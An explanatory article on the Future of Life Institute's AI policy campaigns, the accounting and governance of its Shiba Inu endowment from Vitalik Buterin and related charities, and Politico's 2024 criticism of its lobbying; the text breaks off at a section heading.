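# The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency endowment and the criticism of its lobbying

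## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what may a charity like it do?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that campaigns and makes grants on risks from artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It was small for its first seven years. In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. FLI valued the gift at $665.8 million. Politico reported the sum in March 2024 alongside FLI's work in Washington and Brussels, and critics argued that such a fund could skew AI legislation. Judging that criticism requires knowing what FLI wants and what US law lets a charity do with its money.

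The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in March 2014 with five founders: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our people* page shows that these five still make up the whole board, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. The page also lists 38 staff, 20 of whom work on policy, in posts that cover Europe, the United Kingdom, Korea, the United Nations and the US states.

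The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received its first large sum from Elon Musk, who put up $10 million in 2015. On its *Finances* page, FLI credits him with seed funding for what it calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. The first round of grants divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. FLI now refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic and Musk's company SpaceXAI, and it takes none from governments.

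FLI stayed modest even with Musk's help. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a public summary of the charity's tax filings, lists yearly income of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million from 2015 to 2019. No single year comes near $10 million, so Musk's money seems to have come in instalments or partly by another route. In 2020 income fell to $482,479. FLI spent $468,809 that year, ended it with net assets of $2,360,211 and, as in every year before, reported no salaries. Buterin's gift was worth about 260 times FLI's average annual income for 2015 to 2019, and about 1,380 times its income in 2020, which was a poor year.

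### What FLI asks of governments

On 22 March 2023, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. FLI counts 31,810 signatures. The letter drew headlines and debate, but according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, it did not change the industry's pace.

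The detailed proposals followed over the next few months. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause*, a brief for legislators, covers outside audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm. By May FLI had modelled its central proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration. *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer would submit its safety and security procedures to an audit before a large training run. To release a system above some threshold of capability, the developer would need approval and would have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. Monitoring would continue after release, as it does for medicines. FLI also wanted to prohibit open-source publication of the most powerful systems unless they met especially strict requirements.

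Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, presented the scheme to a US Senate forum in October. He sorted AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and uncontrollable systems far beyond human ability, usually called superintelligence. He wrote that uncontrollable systems should get no licence until adequate controls exist. A licensing law on those lines would therefore in effect ban superintelligence until then. Tegmark also asked for a central federal authority, registration of large purchases of computing power, and liability for the developers of advanced systems. The day after the forum, the Future of Life Institute and the youth advocacy group Encode Justice published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). It backed a tiered federal licence similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat,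 and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed.

By 2025 the ban had become FLI's leading demand. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued for closing "the gates" to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. That October FLI organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a mixed group of signatories that included the Duke of Sussex, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist. The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatures. The prohibition would lift only with strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably". The statement has no end date and names nobody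 to certify that either condition holds, so FLI had gone from seeking a six-month pause to seeking a ban that might never end.

The agenda widened again in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Tegmark helped to coordinate. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, counted 34 principles in it. They include the ban on superintelligence and a demand for off-switches, but much of the rest concerns chatbots and children. The declaration calls for tests before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, and for criminal penalties for executives whose prohibited products target children or whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The same month, FLI attacked a White House plan to override state AI laws without putting meaningful federal protections in their place, in its *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026).

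Some of FLI's proposals now have sponsors in Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes two September 2026 bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence. Neither has become law. A Trump administration executive order also rules out mandatory licensing before release, the central measure in FLI's 2023 programme.

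Some researchers do not accept the premise of FLI's programme. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some of the harshest criticism of the pause letter came from people whose work FLI had cited in it. Some of them had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential paper on the biases and environmental costs of language models. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, complained that FLI had treated questionable ideas as given and had set priorities that suited its own supporters, while AI was already harming people who were not in a position to ignore it. Her complaint was about FLI's interests as well as AI, and she made it a year before Politico wrote about the gift.

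Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, distrusted licensing itself. In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she was criticising the speakers at that hearing and the AI industry, not FLI. She expected licensing to become a box-ticking exercise after which companies would carry on as before without any real liability, and she thought that talk of AGI pushed accountability into the future. Her first point has less force against FLI, which had asked for liability as well as licences. Encode Justice and FLI replied to the second that the choice between present and future harms is a false one, because effective regulation would reduce both. That may be true in principle, but their joint letter does not settle whether legislators who spend a year on superintelligence would have time left for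 biased hiring software.

Worry about advanced AI has spread to the companies that build it. In June 2026, FLI responded to a warning from Anthropic about AI that improves itself, and to news that the company was considering a pause. This strengthens FLI's case that the danger justifies legislation, but it does not address Mitchell's complaint about which harms should take priority and who decides.

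### What the law allows

FLI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a status named after a section of the US tax code. An organisation with this status must serve charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes. In return, it pays no federal income tax on most of what it receives, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It may not campaign for or against candidates, so a committee to elect a mayor would not qualify.

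The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divides these organisations into public charities and private foundations, and it presumes that a new one is a private foundation unless it shows otherwise. A typical private foundation gets its money from one family, such as a couple who sell their company, put the proceeds into the foundation and make grants from it. A typical public charity, such as a local food bank, has many donors. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5 per cent of its assets each year and owes tax on its investment income. A penalty tax also makes lobbying nearly impossible for a private foundation, while a public charity may lobby up to a limit.

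Many public charities keep their status by passing a test of public support over five years. Broadly, at least a third of a charity's support must come from the public or from government, and gifts from any one donor count as public only up to 2 per cent of total support. If a charity collects $2.5 million from hundreds of small donors over the five years and one other donor gives it $50 million, only $1.05 million of the large gift counts as public. Public support is then $3.55 million out of $52.5 million, or less than 7 per cent. The charity fails the test even if it keeps all its small donors, and it also fails a more lenient test that starts at 10 per cent. However, the IRS lets a charity exclude an "unusual grant" from the calculation if the gift was unexpected and large enough to change the result, so a charity can keep its status after a windfall. Private foundations file Form 990-PF,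 whereas ProPublica lists an ordinary Form 990 from FLI for every year from 2014 to 2024, including 2021.

A charity can also avoid foundation status by becoming a supporting organisation of a public charity. For example, a hospital may appoint the directors of a separate fund that holds the hospital's investments and pays for new wards. The fund does not need many small donors, because the hospital oversees it, but the law forbids its large donors to control it.

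A donor-advised fund doesn't require the donor to set up a new organisation. A donor might put $100,000 of shares into an account at a sponsoring charity in December, take the whole deduction for that year, and recommend grants to a museum or an animal shelter over the next decade. The sponsor owns the money from the first day and can legally refuse a recommendation, though sponsors rarely do. Federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

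In the strict sense, an endowment is a gift that the donor requires a charity to keep and invest, such as $1 million left to a college for a scholarship on terms that stop the college from spending it all. In the loose sense, it is any large reserve that pays for each year's work, and the board that set it aside can decide to spend it. FLI describes Buterin's gift as "unconditional" and writes that part of it "serves as an endowment". It spent $46.2 million in 2025, raised little, and covered the gap from "our funds functioning as an endowment". Accountants use nearly the same phrase for a reserve that a board has created by its own choice. FLI can therefore spend the capital as well as the returns, unlike a university with a permanent fund.

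Tax law defines lobbying by a charity more narrowly than everyday speech does, as trying to influence specific legislation by contacting legislators and their staff or urging the public to contact them. A charity's employee who asks a senator's aide to support a particular bill is lobbying. Advocacy is the wider term for everything meant to influence policy or opinion, and much of it falls outside the tax definition of lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), about autonomous weapons, is advocacy. The brief the institute filed in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI is also advocacy rather than lobbying, because a court is not a legislature. The joint letter on licensing is closer to lobbying, because it named two senators and supported a scheme like theirs. Public registers of lobbyists use different definitions. The one in Washington includes some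 contacts with executive officials about policy, and the EU's is broader still, covering most efforts to influence the decisions of EU institutions. A meeting can therefore count as lobbying on one form but not on another, and a charity can report small lobbying figures while running a large campaign.

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge a matter has a secondary interest that may bias their judgement. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when she decides whether its drug works, even if she decides correctly, so saying she has one does not accuse her of wrongdoing. A charity's donor can create the same kind of problem if he stands to profit from a law the charity campaigns for and has some influence over what the charity says.

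Tallinn is the clearest case for such a check at FLI, because he has given money to the charity and votes as one of its five directors. By FLI's own account, he votes under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, no other donor influences its positions, and Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. ProPublica marks FLI's filing for 2022 "reported conflict of interest transactions". Charities must disclose certain dealings with insiders even when nothing is wrong with them, so the mark is a reason to look further but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

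One principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is that AI companies "must not be allowed undue influence over rules that govern them". FLI's critics could say nearly the same about FLI, but they could mean different things by "undue". They might object to the source of the money, if they think Buterin, who supplied it, has something to gain. They might object to its size, in which case $665.8 million would be just as troubling whatever his motives. Or they might object mainly to what FLI asks for, and criticize the money because it is an easier target. Which of these was the objection to FLI, and does the evidence support it?

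## How did a gift of memecoins become a fund, and who controls it?

Buterin received the tokens he gave to FLI without buying them. A developer known only as Ryoshi launched Shiba Inu (SHIB) in August 2020 with a supply of one quadrillion tokens, put half into a trading pool and sent the other half to Buterin's public Ethereum address. Anyone can send tokens to such an address without the owner's permission. The makers of memecoins, joke cryptocurrencies whose price depends on attention, had two reasons to choose Buterin's address. Buyers might take his name as an endorsement, and if he ignored the tokens, they would stay off the market.

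In May 2021, during a memecoin boom, Buterin's memecoins were quoted at billions of dollars, and he began to give them away. He sent about 50 trillion SHIB, quoted at roughly $1 billion, to CryptoRelief, a Covid relief fund for India that Sandeep Nailwal of the Polygon blockchain had started a few weeks earlier. The price of SHIB fell by more than a third within about a day. Buterin also gave some of his memecoins to FLI, and he destroyed most of the remainder by sending them to an address from which nobody can withdraw them.

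### What the tokens were worth

The quoted price of a token is the price of the latest trade. It is a good guide to what $10 of SHIB would sell for, but not to what trillions of tokens would, because each sale pushes the price down for the next.

Much of the early trading in SHIB ran through Uniswap, an exchange that keeps a pool of two currencies instead of matching buyers with sellers. Its software sets the price so that the number of tokens in the pool, multiplied by the amount of money in it, stays constant (fees aside). In a hypothetical pool of 100 trillion tokens and $100 million, a dollar buys a million tokens. If someone sells another 100 trillion tokens, the pool grows to 200 trillion tokens and the money in it falls to $50 million. The seller receives $50 million for tokens quoted at $100 million, and the price drops to a quarter of what it was. Selling ten times the original pool's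 tokens at once, instead of 100 trillion, would raise about $91 million against a quoted value of $1 billion.

A seller who spreads sales over time can get more, because new buyers put money back into the market between sales and some of the tokens can be sold on other exchanges. The risk is that demand fades before the seller finishes. What a holder could get for SHIB in May 2021 therefore depended on who was selling and over how many weeks, and could differ from the quoted price.

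FLI recorded the gift at close to its quoted price. Intellispect, a website that republishes charities' tax returns, lists $665,882,523 of non-cash contributions on FLI's return for 2021, which may include small items from other donors. Under US accounting rules, a charity values an asset that has an active market by multiplying the quoted price by the number of units. It may not apply a discount because selling so many would lower the price.

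The amount FLI received for the tokens is less certain. ProPublica records a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, meaning that FLI sold assets for that much less than their booked value. If FLI sold all its SHIB that year and the whole loss came from those sales, they raised $542.3 million, or 81 per cent of the booked value. But FLI may have kept some tokens into 2022. It ended 2021 with $123.9 million of "other assets", a heading that can cover cryptocurrency, and lost a further $90.0 million on sales the next year. By the end of 2022 it held only $28,400 in digital assets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. If the second loss also came from SHIB, the tokens raised $452.3 million in total. Buterin's later figure, "something like $500M", lies between the two totals.

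FLI's entry in the EU's register of lobbyists gave another figure, €603 million, which appears to be the same gift converted to euros. It matches $665.8 million at about $1.10 to the euro, roughly the exchange rate in spring 2022. At the May 2021 rate of about $1.21, the gift would have been €550 million.

Buterin had expected far less than any of these. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that he thought FLI would cash out no more than $10–25 million of the SHIB. FLI raised at least 18 times the top of that range. This is Buterin's own account, given after he fell out with FLI over its campaigning, so it deserves some caution. Still, he had just seen what his gift to CryptoRelief did to the price, and it was reasonable to expect a small charity to fare worse. In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million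 grant programme funded by the gift, which gave the public little idea of how much more it had.

If Buterin's account is right, FLI created the half-billion-dollar fund by selling the memecoins quickly or skilfully enough to get most of the quoted price, and he had not intended to create one that large. He had attached no conditions to the gift, so the board could decide how to use a sum about 200 times FLI's previous net assets.

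### How $537.1 million became $11.6 million

After the gift, the losses and a year's spending, FLI had net assets of $537.1 million at the end of 2021. By the end of 2022, its net assets had fallen to $11.6 million.

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at start of year | 2.4 | 537.1 |
| Donations | 670.5 | 0.02 |
| Dividends and interest | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Investment losses, net of gains | −122.3 | −150.8 |
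| Grants | −13.5 | −372.7 |
| All other spending | −2.5 | −6.3 |
| Net assets at end of year | 537.1 | 11.6 |

The table's 2021 loss is the $123.6 million lost on asset sales minus about $1.2 million in other gains, a figure inferred from the closing balance.

FLI received only $21,898 in donations in 2022. It earned $4.4 million in dividends and interest and spent $379.0 million, all but $6.3 million of it on grants. Its investments lost $150.8 million, or 28 per cent of what it had held in January. Share prices and cryptocurrency both fell steeply that year. FLI lost $90.0 million by selling assets at a loss. The other $60.8 million presumably came from the fall in value of assets it had not sold, some of which it later gave away. The total loss was more than twice what FLI spent on everything except grants from its founding to the end of 2025.

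About half of the $372.7 million that FLI listed under "grants to charitable organizations" went to two new organisations run by FLI's own directors. FLI used $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a charity in Nevada that is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the internet forum LessWrong. It used another $25,025,000 to establish the Future of Life Foundation, whose purpose includes setting up new institutions.

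The two foundations' first tax returns, republished by Siviq, confirm the transfers. Lightcone received $162,587,667 from related organisations in 2022, including $112.6 million in publicly traded securities. It made one grant of $10 million, had $5.6 million in unrealised losses and ended the year with $147.7 million. The Future of Life Foundation received its $25.0 million and spent nothing. According to its return, it had only just formed and would begin its research and operations in 2023.

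Grant databases account for little of the rest, and their dates can mislead. Kindora, a service for charities looking for funders, dates the founding grant to Lightcone to 2025, three years after Lightcone received it. Grantable, a similar service, counts five named grants by FLI for 2022 and four for 2023. Its year-on-year totals make it possible to work out which of Kindora's entries belong to which year. Besides the two foundations, the recipients in 2022 were:

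- the Improve the News Foundation, a news-comparison project that Tegmark founded, with $2,950,000
- the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, with $1,113,685 to launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation project
- the Good Ventures Foundation, with $161,865 for a fellowship programme in machine learning

The five grants total $191.8 million. The remaining $180.9 million cannot be traced through these databases. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants* page doesn't account for the rest, since it covers only "some of the institutional grants" awarded under that programme. Two of the grants it lists, to the Foresight Institute and to the AI Policy Hub at the University of California, Berkeley, are not among the five.

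One possible explanation is that the $180.9 million went to an organisation abroad. Charities name their American recipients on Schedule I of the tax form, which the databases draw on, but they report foreign grants on Schedule F by region and purpose, without naming the recipient. FLI's return for 2024, for example, shows $665,111 in grants to sub-Saharan Africa and $331,550 to Europe, according to Siviq. The databases don't confirm that the $180.9 million went abroad, and the recipient's name could also be missing because the databases are incomplete.

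The missing entry makes the fund's size uncertain. At the end of 2022, FLI, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation together held $184.3 million. That was roughly all that remained if the untraced money went to outside charities, but the total was nearer $365 million if it went to another body connected with FLI. A critic who quotes $665.8 million as the size of FLI's fund is wrong in either case, because market losses alone had removed more than $270 million by then. The correct figure can't be calculated precisely from FLI's published accounts.

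The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) called the field of large-scale risk "extremely under-resourced" and described a "tremendous opportunity for grantmaking". Putting money into a reserve is consistent with that view, since a charity may expect better opportunities later, but it makes the $372.7 million a poor measure of what FLI gave to other people's work in 2022.

### How the money comes back

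FLI has since relied on grants from Lightcone. The figures below come from the accounts FLI filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* cover 2023 and 2024, and its *Financial Statements* cover 2025.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 5.1 | 21.3 | 45.4 |
| Of which from Lightcone | 4.25 | 21.05 | 45.2 |
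| Grants made | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Total spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Net assets at end of year | 1.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

FLI's audits record donated investments of $4.25 million for 2023 and $21.05 million for 2024. Kindora lists grants from Lightcone to FLI of exactly those amounts, but dates them to 2026. For 2025, the auditors named Lightcone as the donor of $45,197,838 and noted that one donor had supplied 99 per cent of FLI's income.

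FLI covered most of its 2023 spending from the $11.6 million it had kept. Some of that spending was circular, since by the dating above, $6.5 million of the $9.2 million in grants went to Lightcone, while Lightcone sent $4.25 million to FLI. Without that transfer, FLI's 2023 spending was $9.8 million, so the growth since then is steeper than the table shows.

Total spending rose by $28.8 million between 2024 and 2025, and grants to other charities accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. FLI's other spending rose from $10.1 million to $19.5 million. Payroll rose from $3.6 million to $5.0 million, and legal and professional fees rose from $2.0 million to $4.4 million. Spending on advertising and outreach grew faster than either.

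FLI's own balance sheet shows $4.3 million, about a month's spending at the 2025 rate. Lightcone holds the reserve. Kindora appears to put Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million on its latest return, presumably for 2024. Lightcone had given away about $46 million over the previous two years, so its investments must have done well. Its 2025 grant to FLI was about 26 per cent of the $174.4 million. A university that wants its endowment to last for ever typically spends 4 or 5 per cent a year. At its 2025 pace, and with no further gains, Lightcone would run out of money in under four years.

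Each charity must state on its tax return whether it holds an endowment, directly or through a related organisation, including any reserves its board has chosen to set aside. Lightcone answered no for 2022 and FLI answered no for 2024, but FLI describes the reserve as an endowment on its website. The mismatch may only mean that different people filled in the form and wrote the website, and neither answer changes what the board can do with the money.

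The website and the audit also count income differently. On its finances page, FLI treats the reserve as filling a gap between income and spending in 2025. The audit shows hardly any gap, because the auditors count Lightcone's $45.2 million as a contribution. The figures for 2023 differ in the same way. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, gives FLI's stated income for that year as $624,714, which is the audited total for donations minus Lightcone's $4.25 million. There is a good argument for FLI's method, since money from a sister charity isn't new money. But the finances page names Musk and Buterin and never mentions Lightcone, so a visitor would not learn from it where the fund is.

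### Who decides

In 2022, both new foundations had the same four directors: Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. They were also four of FLI's five directors, along with Krakovna, when FLI gave the foundations $187.6 million. Both foundations disclosed that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married.

The overlap has continued. According to the 2025 audit, Aguirre sits on the boards of Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. FLI also shares costs with some of these organizations. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other expenses, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consulting.

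The three charities count their independent directors differently. On the tax form, a director who draws a salary from the charity or a related one is not independent. FLI paid its directors nothing before 2021, but in 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. Lightcone therefore reported one independent director out of four, presumably Tallinn. The Future of Life Foundation had the same four directors in the same year and reported all four as independent. Lightcone's count fits the form's definition, so the Future of Life Foundation's seems to be a mistake. For 2024, FLI reported two independent directors out of five.

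Directors still draw pay from within the group. In 2025 FLI paid one director, most likely Aguirre as chief executive, $470,826 through payroll, and paid $333,185 in consulting fees to a director the auditors did not name. Tegmark received no pay from FLI in 2024 but $457,840 from a related organisation. According to FLI's return for that year, a subcommittee of independent directors set pay by comparison with similar charities. Charities normally pay their chief executives, but it is less usual for several directors to earn money from a fund whose rate of spending they also decide. The board's two independent directors provide only a weak check on them.

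The law partly explains why the boards look like this. The 2025 audit places FLI under section 509(a)(3) of the tax code, which covers supporting organisations. There are three types:

- In Type I, the supported charity controls the supporting one, as a parent company controls a subsidiary.
- In Type II, the same people control both.
- In Type III, the two are separately run but work closely together.

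FLI and Lightcone both report that they are Type II supporting organisations and that the charity they support is the Future of Life Foundation. The same people must control a Type II organisation and the charity it supports, so shared directors are a condition of the status. Critics can reasonably object to this arrangement, but the shared directors alone are not evidence that anyone broke the rules.

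FLI had a strong reason to want this status, because a supporting organisation doesn't have to pass the public-support test. Between 2017 and 2021 FLI took in about $681 million in gifts and investment income, of which gifts other than the tokens made up $12.5 million. Even if all those smaller gifts had counted in full, its public support would have been below 4 per cent, far short of what the test requires. FLI could instead have asked the IRS to treat the tokens as an unusual grant.

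A Type II supporting organisation can rely on one donor's money indefinitely without being subject to the payout rule, the investment tax or the penalty on lobbying that apply to private foundations. The exemption from the lobbying penalty matters most for FLI. Exemption from the payout rule has mattered less, since Lightcone has recently given away far more than the rule would require.

The restrictions apply mainly to donors. Large donors may not control a supporting organisation, and no donor or member of a donor's family may take grants, loans or pay from one. Buterin could not legally run FLI or Lightcone. Tallinn is also a donor, but he controls neither organisation because he has only one of five votes at FLI and one of four at Lightcone.

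On paper, the Future of Life Foundation is at the centre of the arrangement, though it is the smallest body. In 2022 it had $25.0 million and no activities, while Lightcone had nearly six times as much. FLI is eight years older than the foundation, yet its 2024 return gives its mission as "to support the Future of Life Foundation" and counts all $17.4 million of its spending that year as support. FLI explains on the form that the two have the same mission, so a grant to a nuclear war researcher also supports the foundation. The IRS form allows for such grants to third parties. But the foundation's central place seems to reflect a legal requirement more than who does the work.

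All three charities' status depends on the foundation remaining a public charity. On its first return, the foundation counted $500,718 of its $25.0 million as public support, or 2 per cent. New charities have five years before they must meet the public support test, and the foundation's period ends in 2026. If it failed the test and became a private foundation, FLI and Lightcone would lose the basis for their own status. The foundation may have found other donors since 2022, and the rules offer more than one way to pass.

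### What outsiders can check

FLI presents all this as ordinary charity finance that gives it stability and independence, and much of that is fair. Universities and hospitals commonly keep their investments in a separate charity with overlapping directors. FLI also discloses more than many advocacy groups do. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and links to its latest tax return, and its auditors gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion.

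The audit, however, covers only FLI. Working out how much the group holds also requires the separate tax returns of Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation, and tax returns usually appear long after the year they describe. The public versions also omit donors' names, as is standard for US charities. These limits apply to thousands of organisations, but the accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, add another.

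Lightcone's only grant in 2022 was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone wrote on its tax return for that year that it had set up a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. Kindora lists two later grants from Lightcone to the foundation, of $8.5 million and $2.25 million. FLI had given the foundation $10 million in 2021 for charitable work "in support of FLI's mission". The four grants total $30.75 million, but only the 2022 return expressly describes a donor-advised fund.

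The sponsor reports grants from such a fund as its own, among thousands of others. An outsider can see that $10 million went in and that the sponsor made a grant to, say, a think tank, but not that Lightcone recommended the grant. There are harmless reasons to use an account like this, since the sponsor handles the paperwork and can pay projects that have no charity of their own. FLI also named the projects it supported through the same sponsor in 2024, including the youth group Encode and the journalism organisation Tarbell. But such disclosure is voluntary, and it matters who funded the think tank when the funder is a group that pays for policy work.

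Tegmark founded the Improve the News Foundation and is a director of both FLI and Lightcone. The foundation received $8.3 million from FLI between 2021 and 2023 and, according to Kindora's list, a further $8.0 million from Lightcone. The law allows a charity to support a director's other charitable work, and these grants are disclosed on the returns. Whether they were proper depends on whether Tegmark recused himself from the boards' votes, which tax returns do not record. In its return for 2022, Lightcone stated that its board had identified no conflicts of interest that year.

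The public has had one detailed look at how FLI vets a grant. In January 2023 *Expo*, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered a grant of $100,000 to a foundation linked to a far-right news site. The site, *Nya Dagbladet*, had created the foundation itself. The offer was a 2022 letter of intent signed by Tegmark, whose brother, a journalist, had contributed to the paper. Tegmark replied that FLI learned about the paper's positions only during checks some months after the offer, and then immediately withdrew it. FLI said that it had paid nothing, that it had rejected the grant before any journalist got in touch, and that the brother would not have profited.

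By FLI's account, the first check failed and the later one worked. A short search would have shown what kind of newspaper it was, but FLI's chair signed a letter before anyone had done one or acted on the result. FLI was new to giving away money on this scale, which helps explain the lapse more than it excuses it. The episode is weak evidence about how FLI handles the larger sums, because it involved an outside applicant whom staff were supposed to investigate. When FLI funds Lightcone or Lightcone funds FLI, the directors already know the applicant. Apart from auditors and the IRS, the main safeguard in those cases is a conflict-of-interest policy that the same directors apply to themselves.

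## What did the 2024 reporting say, and on what grounds did it object?

Brendan Bordelon, a Politico reporter who covers technology lobbying in Washington, made the size of Buterin's 2021 gift widely known in late March 2024. His evidence was FLI's declaration of the gift in the EU's register of lobbyists.

Bordelon compared FLI's new wealth with that of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the ACLU Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Civil Liberties Union. He reported that FLI grant recipients were advising the US AI Safety Institute, a government office set up in late 2023 to study and test advanced AI, and that FLI planned to create new organisations. He also noted what was still unknown about the money.

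FLI had already created two organisations, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation, in 2022. The comparison with Brookings and the ACLU Foundation fits FLI's first valuation of the gift, but market losses and spending had shrunk the fund well before the article appeared.

Unnamed critics in the article feared that such a fund could skew AI legislation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, criticised FLI by name. (Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the pause letter, is a different researcher.) Melanie Mitchell argued that the money would give FLI influence over lawmakers who do not know the technology. She also argued that licensing and limits on open models, both of which FLI wanted, favour large companies. Ben Cumming, FLI's spokesman, replied that FLI's resources were small beside those of Big Tech. His reply is relevant to her first argument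 but not her second, because a charity of any size can propose a rule that happens to help large companies.

### Politico's other stories about AI money

Politico had been writing about the funding of AI policy since October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was paying for fellows who worked inside the US government, including on the Senate Commerce Committee. Fortune (2023) took the story as a sign that Silicon Valley was trying to sway officials quietly from the inside. Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, though the rules allowed it.

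Early in 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that two charities, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Critics told him that talk of extinction was "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition". The charge about regulation would fit FLI badly, because FLI was asking Congress for a federal licensing system. Mitchell's argument about large companies is close to the charge about competition.

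The series annoyed people who worry about AI. Some effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, speculated that Bordelon was writing hit pieces. *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an opinion piece answering his article on the two charities, blamed access journalism, in which reporters go easy on powerful companies because they need them as sources. Its author claimed that those who want AI developed as fast as possible outspend the sceptics by at least 200 to one, and asked why a reporter would look only at the poorer side.

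Politico also covered the other side's lobbying later in 2024. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. This coverage counts against the theory that Politico was protecting the industry, but it doesn't settle whether the FLI article was fair, which depends on the claims in that article.

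Other coverage of the gift in 2024 added little. A *Philanthropy News Digest* headline put its value at $665 million "in crypto", an amount FLI never held in cash.

### Five grounds for objecting

The claims in Bordelon's article rest on different grounds, and several of them would stand or fall whatever happened to the others.

| Claim | Who made it | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The gift put FLI in the company of Brookings and the ACLU Foundation | Bordelon | Size |
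| The money gives FLI influence over lawmakers who do not know the technology | Melanie Mitchell | Size |
| The fund could skew AI legislation | Unnamed critics | Size |
| Recipients of FLI grants were advising the US AI Safety Institute | Bordelon | Size |
| FLI planned to create new organisations | Bordelon | Size |
| The money came from a cryptocurrency tycoon | Bordelon | Source, by implication |
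| The sum emerged through an EU filing, and some facts about the money were unknown | Bordelon | Secrecy |
| Licensing and limits on open models favour large companies | Melanie Mitchell | Merits of the policies |
| Talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already causes | Unnamed critics and experts | Neglect of present harms |

Bordelon mostly reported facts about the money and left the objections to other people. That is normal in news reporting, but it means readers could not check the reasons or interests of the people who made the most general accusation, that the fund could skew the law. Mitchell's arguments are easier to assess because she signed them.

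### Was the gift secret?

FLI never hid that Buterin had given it money. On 2 July 2021, *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced a $25 million grants programme and thanked "cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community" for it. The newsletter did not mention that the whole gift was more than 26 times that amount.

FLI's tax return for 2021 recorded the total, and a US charity must show its return to anyone who asks. The public copy leaves out donors' names, so an outsider would also have needed the newsletter to identify the donor, but the EU register made this unnecessary. The charge of secrecy is therefore a complaint about prominence, because FLI advertised the donor and the $25 million but disclosed the total only in filings that few people read.

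FLI has been slow to change this. It still called the gift "large and unconditional" on its finances page for 2024 without giving a figure, though it linked to its entry in the EU register. In the version for 2025, it added a link to its latest tax return, but that return covers 2024 and doesn't show the 2021 gift. FLI could end this complaint by stating the gift's value on the page.

### "Crypto" and "tycoon"

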